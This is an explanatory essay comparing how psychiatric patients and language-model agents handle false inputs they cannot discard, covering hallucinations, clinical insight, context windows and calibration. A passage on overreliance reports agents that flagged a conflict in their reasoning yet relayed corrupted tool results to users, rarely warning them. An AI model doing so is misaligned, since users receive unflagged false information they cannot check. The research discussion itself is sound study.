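# Insight into Corrupted Inputs That Cannot Be Discarded, in Patients and in AI Systems

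## Knowing that an input is wrong and still having it

A corrupted input is information that is false or comes from a process that often gives false results. People and computer systems can usually discard such an input once they recognize it. Sometimes they cannot, and the input remains and keeps affecting their judgment even after they have good reason to distrust it. Psychiatry has a long literature on this problem in people. Much of the research on it in AI systems dates from 2026.

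A woman of eighty who has lost most of her sight to macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, might see silent strangers standing in her sitting room in the evenings. She would know that nobody is there and still see them. This is Charles Bonnet syndrome, which affects about 15% of people with visual loss, according to Calvo Valcárcel, Andreo Vidal and colleagues (2026) in *Who Invited the Celebrities?*. *Charles Bonnet Syndrome as Another Cause of Visual Hallucinations* describes patients as having "full or near full insight" that the images are unreal.

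Suppose a company runs an agent in its warehouse. The agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and it can use a stock database, an ordering system and email. A sales clerk asks it whether the warehouse can ship forty pumps today. The agent queries the database and gets back 46. About one count in five has been wrong since a botched software update last month, and the agent's instructions include this fact. No other record of the stock exists, and nobody can count the shelves before tomorrow.

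The woman has to decide whether to speak to the strangers, and the agent has to decide whether to promise the pumps. The comparison covers only how a doubtful input affects later judgments and how its recipient responds, so it does not depend on whether a language model has experiences. The causes also differ, since her images probably arise in a visual system deprived of its normal signal, while the agent's number arrives as text.

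### How text gets into a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the text in front of it, called the context window. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares this window to a working memory, separate from the model's training data. On Anthropic's larger models, the window holds up to a million tokens.

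The user's question may be a tiny part of the context window, which also holds the operator's standing instructions, documents, tool results, and the model's own earlier replies. Each reply becomes part of the input for later turns, so a mistake in the second answer is still in the input for the tenth.

As the model reads a token, it computes a state for it, a long list of numbers that encodes the token in its setting. Later tokens draw on these states through attention. A component called an attention head gives every position so far a weight and adds up what it reads there:

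output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Here v is the information read from a position and α is the weight on it. The weights sum to one and are always positive, so in standard attention a head can give a passage a weight close to zero but not exactly zero. A mid-sized model has about a thousand heads, each with its own weights.

Training gives a model general knowledge, but not current facts such as this morning's stock. Developers supply those through retrieval and tool calls. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and pastes the best ones into the context window. In a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result (the tool return) goes into the window. The cycle can repeat. Anthropic explains in its developer documentation that a single request may set off several searches, with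 the model reading the results each time and deciding whether to search again.

The formatting shows that the 46 came from a tool, but the model has to use other text in its context window, or its training, to infer whether the tool is reliable.

### Ignoring a passage and deleting it

Suppose the operator adds text to the context telling the agent to ignore the stock database. If this instruction comes after the tool return, the model has already computed the states for "46" and can still use them in whatever it writes next. If the instruction comes before the tool return, it can affect how the model encodes the number, but the number is still part of the input.

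In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) gave models a statement that a meeting was on Thursday, a correction moving it to Monday, and the start of a sentence confirming the day. In eight of nine models, the original statement still shifted probability toward Thursday, compared with a control text in which Thursday was the day of a dinner. A model could show this shift and still answer Monday. When Ding blocked the answer's direct access to the Thursday statement, the shift persisted in six of the models because the original day had already passed into the states of later tokens, including those of the correction. Ding concludes that appending a correction is less effective than removing the corrected text.

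Even an irrelevant sentence can affect a model's output. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) placed "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" and found that the score for "Berlin" fell. Across four practical tasks, blocking about ten attention heads from attending to such irrelevant text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy. Recovering 97.6% required running the model on the same question without the extra text and swapping in the final state from that run.

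An instruction to avoid a subject has to name it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told models to avoid a given concept and kept only the outputs that did so. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states still detected the forbidden concept, more strongly than when the prompt had not mentioned it, and the finished text shifted measurably towards it. Keeping a word out of an answer is a different task from disregarding a false number, but an operator who writes "ignore the count of 46" also repeats 46 in the context window.

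Deletion avoids all this because it happens outside the model. Software removes the passage before the model reads the text, so the model never forms internal states for it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a working version. When a conversation passes a set length, the service replaces the oldest tool results with placeholders before the prompt reaches Claude. The customer's application keeps the full history. Anthropic built the feature to save space and keep the model focused, so it clears results by age, regardless of whether they are true. A developer who knows that a particular result is bad can also remove it before the prompt reaches the model.

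In long conversations, models often misread the task early and then stick to the misreading because their first replies remain in the context window. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) cites experiments by Huang and colleagues in which leaving out the assistant's earlier messages recovered much of the lost accuracy.

### When deletion is not an option

Discarding an input removes it so that it has no effect, while discounting it means keeping it but giving it less weight. Discarding is cleaner, but it mostly isn't possible in the warehouse.

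The database is the only source, so without the 46 the agent can only refuse to answer or guess, and the clerk is worse off either way.

The database is also mostly right, with four counts in five correct, so a return of 46 is still a reason to expect pumps on the shelf. Faulty material is often partly right like this. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave models wrong draft solutions to hard problems. On one set of 21 competition mathematics problems, a model called Nemotron-32B scored 80% unaided and 65% with a wrong draft in its context window. When it first filtered the draft down to the steps it judged correct and useful, it scored 92%, better than if it had discarded the draft. The filtering step also used a fresh outline of the problem, which may explain part of the gain, and most of the other models still scored lower after filtering than they did unaided.

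Sometimes the bad record is what needs to be investigated. If a manager asks next week why the company promised pumps it did not have, the explanation is what the database returned that morning. Anthropic's arrangement stores the full history outside the context window, which is enough if a person investigates, but an agent tracing the fault would need the false number put back into its context window.

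Faults are also discovered late, after other conclusions already depend on them. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions living in Paris and later wants the fact removed. Deleting the two messages that state it is not enough, because two later replies, which the model wrote with those messages in its window, still reveal the location. Ohrimenko therefore counts a reply as tainted if the model produced it with the unwanted message, or another tainted reply, in its window. In a system that always feeds back the whole conversation, that means every reply after the fault. Ohrimenko's remedy is to show the model only the most relevant past messages and record which ones were used for each reply, so that fewer replies have to be deleted. This cleans up the text, but it does not undo actions already taken. By the time someone discovers the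 miscount, the warehouse agent may have confirmed the order and booked a lorry.

Finally, it may not be possible to separate the bad part from the good. Agents on long jobs often replace their history with a summary that the model writes, a step that Anthropic calls compaction. This step can turn a wrong count of "46" into "enough pumps for this week's orders", with no number to search for and no source attached. If the fault is in the model's internal states, there may be no passage to cut.

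### Log-odds and calibration

An input can be partly discounted, so measuring how much requires a scale. Probabilities are awkward for this because moving from 89% to 99% takes much more evidence than moving from 50% to 60%, even though both are steps of 10 percentage points. Researchers often use log-odds instead, defined as the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a claim is true.

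Suppose that before the query the agent puts the chance that there are forty pumps on the shelf at 50%, so the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are 0. After the query it puts the chance at 80%. The odds are now 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the database return has raised the log-odds by about 1.39. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would add another 1.39, giving odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. An input that carries no information should leave the log-odds unchanged.

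On the same scale, the pull that Ding measured ran from 0.6 to 2.3 in the eight models, which means that the cancelled statement multiplied the odds of Thursday against Monday by between about two and ten, relative to the control. An input's residual influence is any effect it has beyond what its known reliability warrants. In simple cases, the amount that a source of given reliability should add can be calculated exactly.

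An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the warehouse agent says it is 80% sure of each of a hundred stock counts, about eighty should be correct. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how models monitor and regulate their own processing, distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An agent that says "80%" about every count is perfectly calibrated if four in five are right, but its confidence doesn't help the clerk find the wrong ones.

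### Recognition, weighting and disclosure

An agent with a corrupted input that it cannot discard needs to do three things: register that the input is unreliable (recognition), let it affect the conclusion by the right amount (weighting), and tell the user (disclosure). Any one of these can fail even when the other two succeed, so an agent that notices the fault may still give the input the wrong weight or fail to disclose it.

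An agent that discounts and reports every fault it detects in its inputs will still mislead its users if it misses one. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes a related failure, with a method for finding words in the context whose removal changes what a model writes, although the model judges that removing them would change nothing. Failing to recognise that an input has influence is slightly different from failing to recognise that it is unreliable, but the practical result is similar. If a user asks such a model what its answer is based on, the list will omit something that mattered.

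Models can give an input the wrong weight even when the prompt states how unreliable it is. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small models four-option questions along with a hint from a predictor of declared accuracy. A predictor with 25% accuracy is no better than chance here, so its hint should not shift the log-odds. Both models tested moved substantially towards the hinted answer, even when the declared accuracy was zero. Perhaps models of that size failed to register the declaration. Cheng and colleagues have evidence that bears on this, from runs in which a model had itself judged the draft in its window to be incorrect. In those runs, GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did with no draft, while the Nemotron models largely recovered.

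*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that models often failed to correct a false claim inside a routine task, with a task background and a required output format, even when they had corrected the same claim on its own. The task prompt also discouraged unsolicited comment, so some of this silence came from models following instructions, but the user still gets a document containing the false claim.

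These failures can also occur together. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) fed agents corrupted results from web searches and from a program that runs code. When agents repeated the corrupted content in their answers, they warned the user 4.2% of the time. Yet in the code task, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their written reasoning in 88% and 96% of the runs that ended this way. In the warehouse, an agent doing this would note in its reasoning that the count looks wrong, then tell the clerk, "Yes, we have 46 in stock."

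## Insight, and hallucinations that the person knows are unreal

An AI agent that notes in its reasoning that a stock count looks wrong, but gives the clerk the count anyway, seems both to know about the fault and not to know. Psychiatrists have argued over patients in a similar position since at least the 1930s. They call this knowledge insight, which here means recognising that one's own experience is not a reliable guide to the world. In 1934 the London psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis provisionally defined insight as "a correct attitude to morbid change in oneself", where "morbid" means due to illness, but warned that nearly every word of the definition needed discussion.

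### One word for several abilities

Most of that discussion has concerned psychosis, in which people have hallucinations (perceptions without an outside cause), delusions (fixed false beliefs) or both. Psychiatrists long treated insight as something these patients either had or lacked. In a 1973 World Health Organization study of schizophrenia, raters found no insight in 97% of patients. But an earlier team interviewed 68 people with chronic schizophrenia, and only about a third denied having any mental illness. David (1990), in *Insight and psychosis*, reviewed both studies and attributed the difference to how the researchers had assessed insight and, above all, to the stage of the illness.

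Anthony David, a British psychiatrist, proposed dividing insight into three overlapping abilities: recognising that one has a mental illness, relabelling particular experiences as symptoms (for instance, realising that a voice was a hallucination), and accepting treatment. He separated these because patients often have one without another. He cites a study of 100 people with chronic schizophrenia, 31 of whom agreed that they needed a hospital, a psychiatrist or a doctor. Of those 31, 14 took their medication, as did 12 of the other 69.

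Relabelling can also be selective. Among 113 men about to leave hospital after treatment for schizophrenia, 23% said that their own delusions and hallucinations showed that they were or had been ill, but 46% said that they would regard another person who reported hearing voices as mentally ill. Evidently, some of these men took hearing voices as a sign of mental illness in other people but not in themselves.

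Researchers have since built several rating scales for insight. *The assessment of insight across cultures* lists the main ones, including the Schedule for Assessment of Insight, which follows David's three parts, and the Scale to Assess Unawareness of Mental Disorder. In David's version, the interviewer asks whether the patient has an illness, then whether the illness is mental, then how the patient explains it. *Removing Compliance* objects that all the commonly used scales give points for agreeing that one is ill. Even without the questions about treatment, a patient has to accept the medical account to score well.

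Lawyers have made a related complaint about the word "correct" in Lewis's definition. *Dangerous Liaisons?*, an analysis of expert evidence in England's Court of Protection, argues that the word implies that a patient who disagrees with the psychiatrist needs correcting, although psychiatrists sometimes get the diagnosis wrong. David (2019), in *Insight and psychosis: the next 30 years*, accepts that psychiatric categories are open to dispute. He replies that a patient's view of their own health may also conflict with the views of family and of other people who have had the same condition, and that it is reasonable to call this a lack of insight even when no doctor is involved. He also advises clinicians to describe the patient's actual arguments instead of just calling insight "partial".

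The objection is strongest when the dispute is over a diagnosis. It is much weaker when the dispute is over whether a man is standing by the window, because other people can look. Relabelling is therefore the part of David's scheme that applies best to corrupted inputs in general, since it concerns whether to trust a particular experience, and someone else can often check.

More insight is not always better. In 1990, David asked whether a person could have too much of it, and described people who attribute their mental life to illness or torment themselves over whether they are sane. This is over-distrust, the rejection of reliable inputs. Insight is also associated with low mood, and in his 2019 review David calls the link well established in most of the conditions where researchers have looked for it. It is unclear which causes the other.

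### Cognitive insight and the Beck scale

Someone can accept that they have schizophrenia and still never question their own conclusions. In 2004, the American psychiatrist Aaron Beck, who founded cognitive therapy, and his colleagues introduced the term "cognitive insight" for the willingness to question one's own beliefs and accept correction. The knowledge that one is ill, which David and the older scales describe, then became known as "clinical insight".

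The Beck Cognitive Insight Scale is a questionnaire of 15 statements. People rate their agreement with each on a four-step scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (completely). Nine statements cover self-reflectiveness, for example, roughly, that some experiences that seemed very real may have been imagination. The other six cover self-certainty, for example that one can trust one's own judgment at all times. Self-reflectiveness scores therefore range from 0 to 27 and self-certainty scores from 0 to 18. (If a researcher numbers the steps from 1 to 4, the maximum scores are 36 and 24.) The composite score is self-reflectiveness minus self-certainty, and a higher composite means more cognitive insight.

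Meta-analyses have found only a weak correlation between clinical insight and scores on this scale, which suggests that the two kinds of insight are distinct. David (2019) calls the weak correlation surprising. He also cites a study of people after a first episode of psychosis in which better cognitive insight predicted fewer symptoms one and four years later. It is not known whether poor cognitive insight makes a person more likely to develop psychosis. Metacognitive training teaches people with psychosis to notice hasty and overconfident judgments, a skill much like cognitive insight.

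A questionnaire like this measures an attitude, not whether the attitude is justified. A person who is nearly always right and says so gets a low composite score, while a person who doubts everything gets a high one. Psychologists who study metacognition, people's ability to reflect on their own thinking, instead ask for a judgment with a known answer, such as whether some dots moved left or right, and for the person's confidence in it. They then work out how far the confidence was justified. Researchers test the calibration of language models in a similar way.

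Of the two, cognitive insight is closer to what an AI system needs, because a model has no illness to acknowledge. Similarly, David points out that researchers can study cognitive insight in healthy volunteers, without the stigma and treatment effects that complicate studies of patients.

### When words and conduct disagree

David describes a 23-year-old woman with severe bipolar disorder who had spent a long time in psychodynamic therapy and then moved to a unit that favoured drug treatment. When asked what was wrong with her, she sometimes said that her ego boundaries fused with her mother's, and at other times that she had been born with a chemical imbalance. Both statements acknowledge an illness, and either might be true, but David calls them pseudo-insight because she was repeating explanations she had overheard.

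He suggests that to tell it from real insight, a clinician has to find out what part the explanation plays in the patient's thinking. If "an excess of a neurotransmitter" plays the same part as radiation from Mars would, the patient has only learned a phrase. The patient only has to accept that something is affecting their ability to think or perceive. They don't have to be right about the cause, since scientists may later revise the chemistry without anyone losing their insight.

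Software can easily produce something similar. Suppose the warehouse company adds "AI can make mistakes" to every reply from its agent. The warning is true, but it appears whether the count is right or wrong, so the clerk learns nothing from it about the 46 pumps.

Some patients show the opposite mismatch, insisting on a delusion but not acting on it. Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist who coined the word schizophrenia, described patients who maintained that they were emperors or popes but did humble chores in the asylum. Psychiatrists call this double bookkeeping, as if the patient kept one set of accounts for the delusion and another for daily life. Other patients do act on their delusions. In a passage that David quotes, Bleuler describes a man who left his asylum for a country inn to await the Queen of Holland, who he said wished to marry him. He could be removed only by force.

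Patients who say they are emperors but still sweep the floor express no insight at all, yet they seem to give the delusion very little weight when they act. They may only half believe it, or they may believe it sincerely but in a way that is cut off from their decisions, so that being an emperor has no bearing on whether to sweep the floor. We cannot tell from behaviour alone which explanation is right. Less dramatic mismatches between what patients say and do are common on psychiatric wards. In a group of 52 patients with schizophrenia, many kept answering "no" when asked whether they were ill or needed treatment, yet were clearly willing to take medication in hospital.

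The same caution applies to tests of AI systems. If a model reads a false document and answers correctly, it may have recognised the document as false, or it may not have used it. A tester would have to ask about the document separately.

People with Anton syndrome do not recognize at all that they are blind. A stroke or injury has destroyed the visual areas of their brain, but they deny being blind and, when asked to describe the room, make up a description. *Hallucinations in an Elderly Patient with Severe Visual Impairment* (Buttar and Kaell, 2018) attributes this to a disconnection in which the speech areas no longer receive input from the damaged visual areas and produce a response without it. Doctors call such made-up accounts confabulation, and the person giving one is not lying.

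This kind of unawareness is called anosognosia, and it can occur with other losses as well. David recounts the case of a man paralysed on his left side who did not recognise his own left hand. The examiner held it between his own two hands and asked whose hands they were. The patient replied calmly that all three belonged to the examiner.

David's categories hardly apply to Anton syndrome. Patients have no odd experience to relabel, as far as they can tell, and may cooperate fully with doctors. Asking more questions will only bring further fluent answers. The doctor finds the fault by other means, such as scanning the brain or silently holding up an object.

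### Charles Bonnet syndrome

Loss of sight can also cause visual hallucinations. In 1760 the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described his grandfather, Charles Lullin, an 89-year-old magistrate with failing sight after cataract surgery. Lullin saw men, women, birds and buildings of changing size, and knew that his own mind was producing them.

People with Charles Bonnet syndrome most often report seeing figures, faces, animals, landscapes or repeating patterns. *Beyond Hyperexcitability* (Altieri and Battaglini, 2026), a review of research on the syndrome's causes, reports that 72% of the hallucinations are in colour, about 63% involve movement, and 85% appear in the centre of the visual field. The images usually last from seconds to minutes, though some people report hours. They are also sharp, so someone who can no longer make out a real face may see an imaginary one in perfect detail.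 The review cites pooled prevalence estimates of 10.2% among eye patients generally and 19.7% among people with significant visual impairment.

The usual explanation is that neurons in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, compensate when the eyes send them less input. To keep their overall activity near its normal level, they strengthen their existing connections and become easier to set off. Eventually they fire with no outside cause. If this happens in an area that normally responds to faces, the person sees a face. Brain scans support that last step, showing activity in the face area during hallucinations of faces and in colour areas during coloured ones.

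Altieri and Battaglini also describe a computer simulation of the process by Reichert and colleagues, who modeled the visual cortex with a neural network trained to generate images. They cut off the network's input and let its units adjust their excitability. After a delay, the network began to produce structured images. The delay matches the one patients often report between losing their sight and seeing the first figures. Damage to one part of the simulated visual field produced images in that part, as it does in patients.

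This cannot be the full explanation. Most people who lose their sight never have such hallucinations, and the rest have them only occasionally, even though the damage to their eyes is permanent. The scenes are also more coherent than we would expect from random firing. Altieri and Battaglini conclude that lost input is necessary but not sufficient. In their view, it weakens the evidence from the eyes, so the brain's own expectations are less constrained and can be mistaken for something seen.

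### How people find out

Nothing in this mechanism marks the image as false, and the image's sharpness makes it seem more real. People have to use other evidence to work out that it is unreal.

Some of that evidence is the content of the hallucination. A person can tell at once that a tiny man in bright clothes on the breakfast table is unreal, but a cat on the sofa is harder to recognize as a hallucination if the household has a cat. According to Altieri and Battaglini, up to 60% of patients are confused at first about what they are seeing, particularly when the image suits its surroundings.

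Checking helps people recognize plausible hallucinations. A person can walk up to the figure, stare straight at it, speak to it, blink or turn on a light, and any of these may make it vanish. If it does, it was probably a hallucination. The test is not conclusive, because some hallucinations stay. But it gives the person evidence that did not come from the hallucination, and the warehouse agent cannot get comparable independent evidence before tomorrow.

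Buttar and Kaell report on a woman of 80, blind in one eye and with failing sight in the other, who had been seeing creatures with tentacles in her eggs, juice and stool for eight weeks. She took samples to an urgent care centre, which sent her to hospital. Cultures of her blood and urine were normal, and brain scans showed nothing new. During her stay she told the doctors that she fully understood the tentacles were hallucinations, and the team judged her insight intact. Her decision to bring samples suggests that she had been less sure earlier, or at least thought they were worth checking. The doctors ruled out Anton syndrome, diagnosed Charles Bonnet syndrome and explained it to her and her family.

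StatPearls' *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, a reference article for clinicians, describes people's knowledge that their hallucinations are unreal as "complete". The finding that 60% are confused at first suggests that for many people this knowledge becomes complete over time. Insight is also one of the criteria for the diagnosis, so a person with poor sight who remained convinced that the hallucinations were real would tend to receive a different diagnosis and not be counted in the statistics. Buttar and Kaell use a looser criterion, "partially or fully intact insight", which includes people who are still in doubt.

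Knowing that a hallucination is unreal does not make it disappear, just as a visual illusion persists after it has been explained. Patients who know this may also not tell anyone. In one survey that Altieri and Battaglini cite, 63% of patients feared that others would label them mentally ill. Buttar and Kaell cite another in which only 9% had sought medical advice, and only half of those received a detailed explanation. StatPearls notes that few people mention their hallucinations unless someone asks. Many of these patients recognise that what they see is unreal but keep quiet because they expect to be worse off if they disclose it.

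### Telling imagined from perceived

Healthy people face a mild form of the same problem all the time, since they imagine and remember things as well as perceive them. Reality monitoring is the process of distinguishing what one imagined from what one perceived. Most experiments on it have tested memory. A participant reads some words and imagines others, and later has to say which were which. They may remember a word well but be wrong about whether they read it or imagined it.

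In 1910, the American psychologist Cheves Perky showed that people can make this mistake while they are still looking. She asked volunteers to picture an object, such as a banana, on a blank screen. Without telling them, she had a very faint picture of the object projected onto it. The volunteers described what was on the screen as their own imagining. This is the opposite of taking a hallucination for reality, but the reason is related. A faint image gives little sign of its origin, and the volunteers relied on their belief that they were imagining.

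Drori, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2020), in *UnReal?*, set out a more general account of how people judge whether a perception is real. The brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and a large mismatch between prediction and input counts as evidence that the perception is not real. In their example, a person who sees a pink elephant may conclude that their glasses are tinted, that they are hallucinating, or that pink elephants exist, depending on what they already believe about the world. If this account is right, the cat on the sofa is more deceptive than the tiny man on the table because the cat matches what the brain expected.

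To measure people's sensitivity to such mismatches, Drori and colleagues built a virtual apartment that they could distort by making the picture grainy, tilting the room, stretching or narrowing it, or changing the viewer's apparent height. In one experiment, 15 healthy volunteers saw two versions of the apartment for two seconds each, one of them distorted, and said whether they were the same. The researchers adjusted the distortion after every answer until they found the smallest change each person could detect. These thresholds stayed fairly stable within each person for every distortion except the tilt. Less sensitive people reported more early signs of psychosis on a questionnaire, though a correlation among 15 healthy people is weak evidence about patients.

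Another 15 volunteers searched the apartment for a teddy bear for up to ten seconds at a time, then rated how real the apartment had felt from 0 to 100. Every kind of distortion lowered the ratings. The volunteers knew throughout that they were wearing a headset, so their ratings measured a feeling of reality that can change independently of what a person knows. A figure may feel very real to someone with Charles Bonnet syndrome even though they know it isn't.

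A language model given a summary without sources cannot tell from the summary where each claim came from, like a participant in a memory experiment who remembers a word but not whether they read it or imagined it.

### Parkinson's disease, where insight can fade

Parkinson's disease, a progressive brain disorder that mainly affects movement, shows that people can lose insight after gaining it, although Charles Bonnet syndrome gives the opposite impression. Between 20% and 40% of treated patients with Parkinson's have hallucinations, and the drugs contribute to them. Most of these drugs restore the action of dopamine, a chemical messenger that the disease depletes, and hallucinations were much rarer before such drugs existed.

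The German Society of Neurology's guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, describes the typical order in which symptoms appear. Vivid dreams and nightmares come first. Patients may then mistake objects for people or sense that someone is in the room. Later they have formed hallucinations that they know are unreal, such as seeing a family pet that died years ago. Some patients eventually have delusions or hallucinations without insight. The early cases in *Clinical and Functional Connectivity Markers in Prediction of Hallucinations in Parkinson's Disease* fit this order. Researchers followed 103 patients for two years, and 20 began to hallucinate. Of those 20, 15 had only minor forms, four had formed hallucinations with insight, and one had them without insight.

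Neurologists rate these symptoms on the Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale (UPDRS). Its current version, the MDS-UPDRS, covers them in item 1.2. Most of the long-term research used the older version, which has slightly different steps.

| Score | MDS-UPDRS item 1.2 | Older UPDRS item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No hallucinations or psychotic behaviour | None |
| 1 | Illusions or unformed hallucinations, with insight | Vivid dreaming |
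| 2 | Formed hallucinations independent of the surroundings, with insight | "Benign" hallucinations, with insight |
| 3 | Formed hallucinations, insight lost | Hallucinations without insight |
| 4 | Delusions or paranoia | Delusions or florid psychosis |

To score the current item, a clinician asks whether the patient has seen, heard, smelled or felt things in the past week that were not really there. A patient at step 3 can honestly answer no, because they believe the things were there. For this reason, the clinicians in *Schizotypy in Parkinson’s disease predicts dopamine-associated psychosis* asked relatives or carers about loss of insight whenever they could.

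Christopher Goetz, a neurologist at Rush University in Chicago, and his colleagues studied how long patients stay at step 2. They found 48 patients in their records who had hallucinations with insight and were receiving no treatment for them, and followed each for at least three years or until insight failed. *The malignant course of "benign hallucinations" in Parkinson disease* (2006) reports that 81% lost insight or became delusional. Of the other nine, seven had their Parkinson's drugs reduced because of the hallucinations, and three of those seven also received antipsychotics. Counting these treatment changes as progression brought the total to 96% and left two patients with stable, untreated hallucinations. The researchers recommended that doctors stop using the word "benign".

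The 81% and the 96% measure different things. The 96% includes patients who still knew their hallucinations were unreal but whose doctors had cut a dose, so it partly reflects doctors' decisions. The 81% reflects the patients' own condition, but they were receiving whatever care their doctors thought best, and the disease might progress differently without treatment. The patients had also been hallucinating for an unknown length of time when they entered the study, according to *Hallucinations Are Not 'Benign' in Parkinson's Disease*, a news report in The Hospitalist.

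A later study suggests that antipsychotics could help patients keep their insight. Goetz, Fan and Leurgans (2008), in *Antipsychotic medication treatment for mild hallucinations in Parkinson's disease*, identified 64 patients at their first hallucinations with insight. Eight of the 31 who went on to take antipsychotics lost insight or became delusional, compared with 30 of the 33 who did not take them. These raw counts overstate the drugs' benefit, because a patient who lost insight within weeks had little time to be prescribed one beforehand. Goetz and colleagues accounted for this with a statistical model in which treatment could change over time, and still found that the risk of getting worse at any given moment was about 84% lower on the drugs.

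However, doctors chose which patients received antipsychotics rather than assigning them at random. Three of the clinic's six specialists accounted for 75% of the treated patients, and their patients may have differed from the others in ways the records do not show. The drugs may protect insight, or they may have gone partly to patients who would have kept it anyway. Goetz and colleagues call for a randomised trial, which could distinguish between these explanations.

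The same researchers also followed 89 patients for ten years. At the start, 20 had hallucinations with insight and nine had them without. Hallucinations became more common and more severe over the decade. By the end, 61 patients had died and one was too ill to take part, so the final interviews came from 27 survivors. The general direction agrees with the shorter studies, but the data for the last years come from few people.

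Papapetropoulos, Katzen and colleagues (2008) found less uniform results in *A questionnaire-based (UM-PDHQ) study of hallucinations in Parkinson's disease*. They interviewed 70 consecutive patients at a clinic in Miami. Of these, 31 reported hallucinations, and the standard UPDRS questions had missed five of them. Asked whether the hallucinations were real, 11 said no, ten said yes, seven said sometimes, and three could not tell. The hallucinations had gone away on their own in nine of the 31 (29%). Papapetropoulos and colleagues take this as a sign that the steady progression from dreams to psychosis may not apply to everyone.

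Their result does not directly contradict Goetz's. They describe no follow-up, so a remission might have been temporary, and the end of a patient's hallucinations does not show that insight would have lasted if the hallucinations had continued. The seven who answered "sometimes" may matter more. Goetz and colleagues stopped following a patient in the 2006 study at the first score of 3 or 4, so a patient who lost insight one month and regained it the next would have counted as having progressed. If insight often comes and goes, the 81% includes some people who lost it only temporarily.

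Papapetropoulos and colleagues found no sign that insight fades because the patient's thinking in general is declining. On the Mini-Mental State Examination, a brief test of memory, orientation and language with a maximum score of 30, the patients who said "no" averaged 24.2, those who said "sometimes" 25.2 and those who said "yes" 24.9. The groups were small, and the researchers acknowledge that such a short test can miss the kinds of impairment typical of Parkinson's disease. Even so, a patient who does well on it may still believe the hallucinated people are real.

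## Why knowing an input is false does not cancel its influence

Healthy people also experience things they know to be untrue, such as visual illusions. Someone who learns that a news report was wrong has no illusion to keep seeing, but the report may still affect what they conclude about the event. Knowing that an input is false can therefore fail to change the experience or fail to remove all of its effect on judgment. These failures can occur separately, because a person might see something false and still reason only from what they know.

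### The Müller-Lyer illusion

In 1889 the German psychiatrist Franz Müller-Lyer published a figure with two lines of equal length. One line has ordinary arrowheads at its ends, and the other has them reversed, so that they open outwards. The second line looks longer. Measuring them with a ruler shows that they match, but once the ruler is gone the second line looks longer again.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor used cases like this to argue that vision is a module, a specialised system that works from the signal in the eyes and its own built-in assumptions and has no access to the person's beliefs. The viewer knows what the ruler showed, but the visual system cannot use that knowledge. Fodor thought this was useful, since an animal that saw whatever it expected to see would be slow to notice a predator. In 1999 the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn defended a narrower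 version, in which only early vision, the stage that works out properties such as shape and depth, has no access to beliefs. Beliefs can still direct a person's attention beforehand and affect how they interpret the result.

The main objection is that many experiments seem to show beliefs and desires changing what people see. In 1947 Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children exaggerated more than rich ones. Later researchers could reproduce the coin result only when people judged from memory, and interest faded, but it has since revived. In *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Scholl (2016) count more than 175 papers since 1995 reporting such effects, such as hills looking steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, or a banana in a grey photograph looking slightly yellow.

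Firestone and Scholl reply that none of these studies shows a real change in perception. They complain that researchers look for an effect where their theory predicts it but never check that it disappears where the theory says it should. They ran this check on a report that people who think about an unethical act see the room as darker. In the original experiment, people rated the room's brightness with a number. Firestone and Scholl had people choose a matching grey patch instead. If everything looked darker to these people, the patches would look darker too and the effect would cancel out. People still chose a darker patch, so something other than how the room looked must have changed their answers. Firestone and Scholl also tested a report that doorways look narrower to people holding a wide rod. People gave their answer by having the experimenter adjust a second doorway, which should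 have looked narrower too, but the effect remained.

Experiments like these refute only the particular reports they test, and most of the 175 papers have not been tested this way. Another objection is that the strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion seems to differ between societies, which would mean that years in particular surroundings can alter it. Firestone and Scholl accept that long exposure can change how vision handles its input, but they attribute the change to what the eyes have received, not to what the person believes. In any case, the disputed effects are slight changes in how things look. They fall far short of a belief making an illusion disappear, just as understanding Charles Bonnet syndrome does not stop a patient from seeing strangers in the room.

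### Flying by the instruments

A false experience that persists need not lead to a wrong action. A pilot in cloud cannot see the horizon and cannot rely on the balance organs of the inner ear instead, because they respond to changes in rotation but miss very slow ones. If the left wing drops gradually, the pilot may feel nothing. When the pilot then levels the wings briskly, the inner ear registers a roll to the right, and the aircraft seems to be banking right although the attitude indicator, an instrument that displays an artificial horizon, shows it flying level. A pilot who trusted the feeling over the indicator would roll left again, back into the original bank.

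Instructors cannot train this feeling away, so they teach pilots to read the attitude indicator, check it against the other instruments, and move the controls to keep the indicated wings level, no matter what they feel. Doubting the feeling is not enough, because a busy pilot still has to decide how to move the controls and may give in to the feeling. The procedure settles that decision in advance, so the pilot also doesn't have to estimate how strong the false feeling is.

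This works only because the aircraft has instruments that do not depend on the pilot's inner ear. A person who has heard a false story about an event usually has no independent source that is as easy to check.

### The warehouse fire

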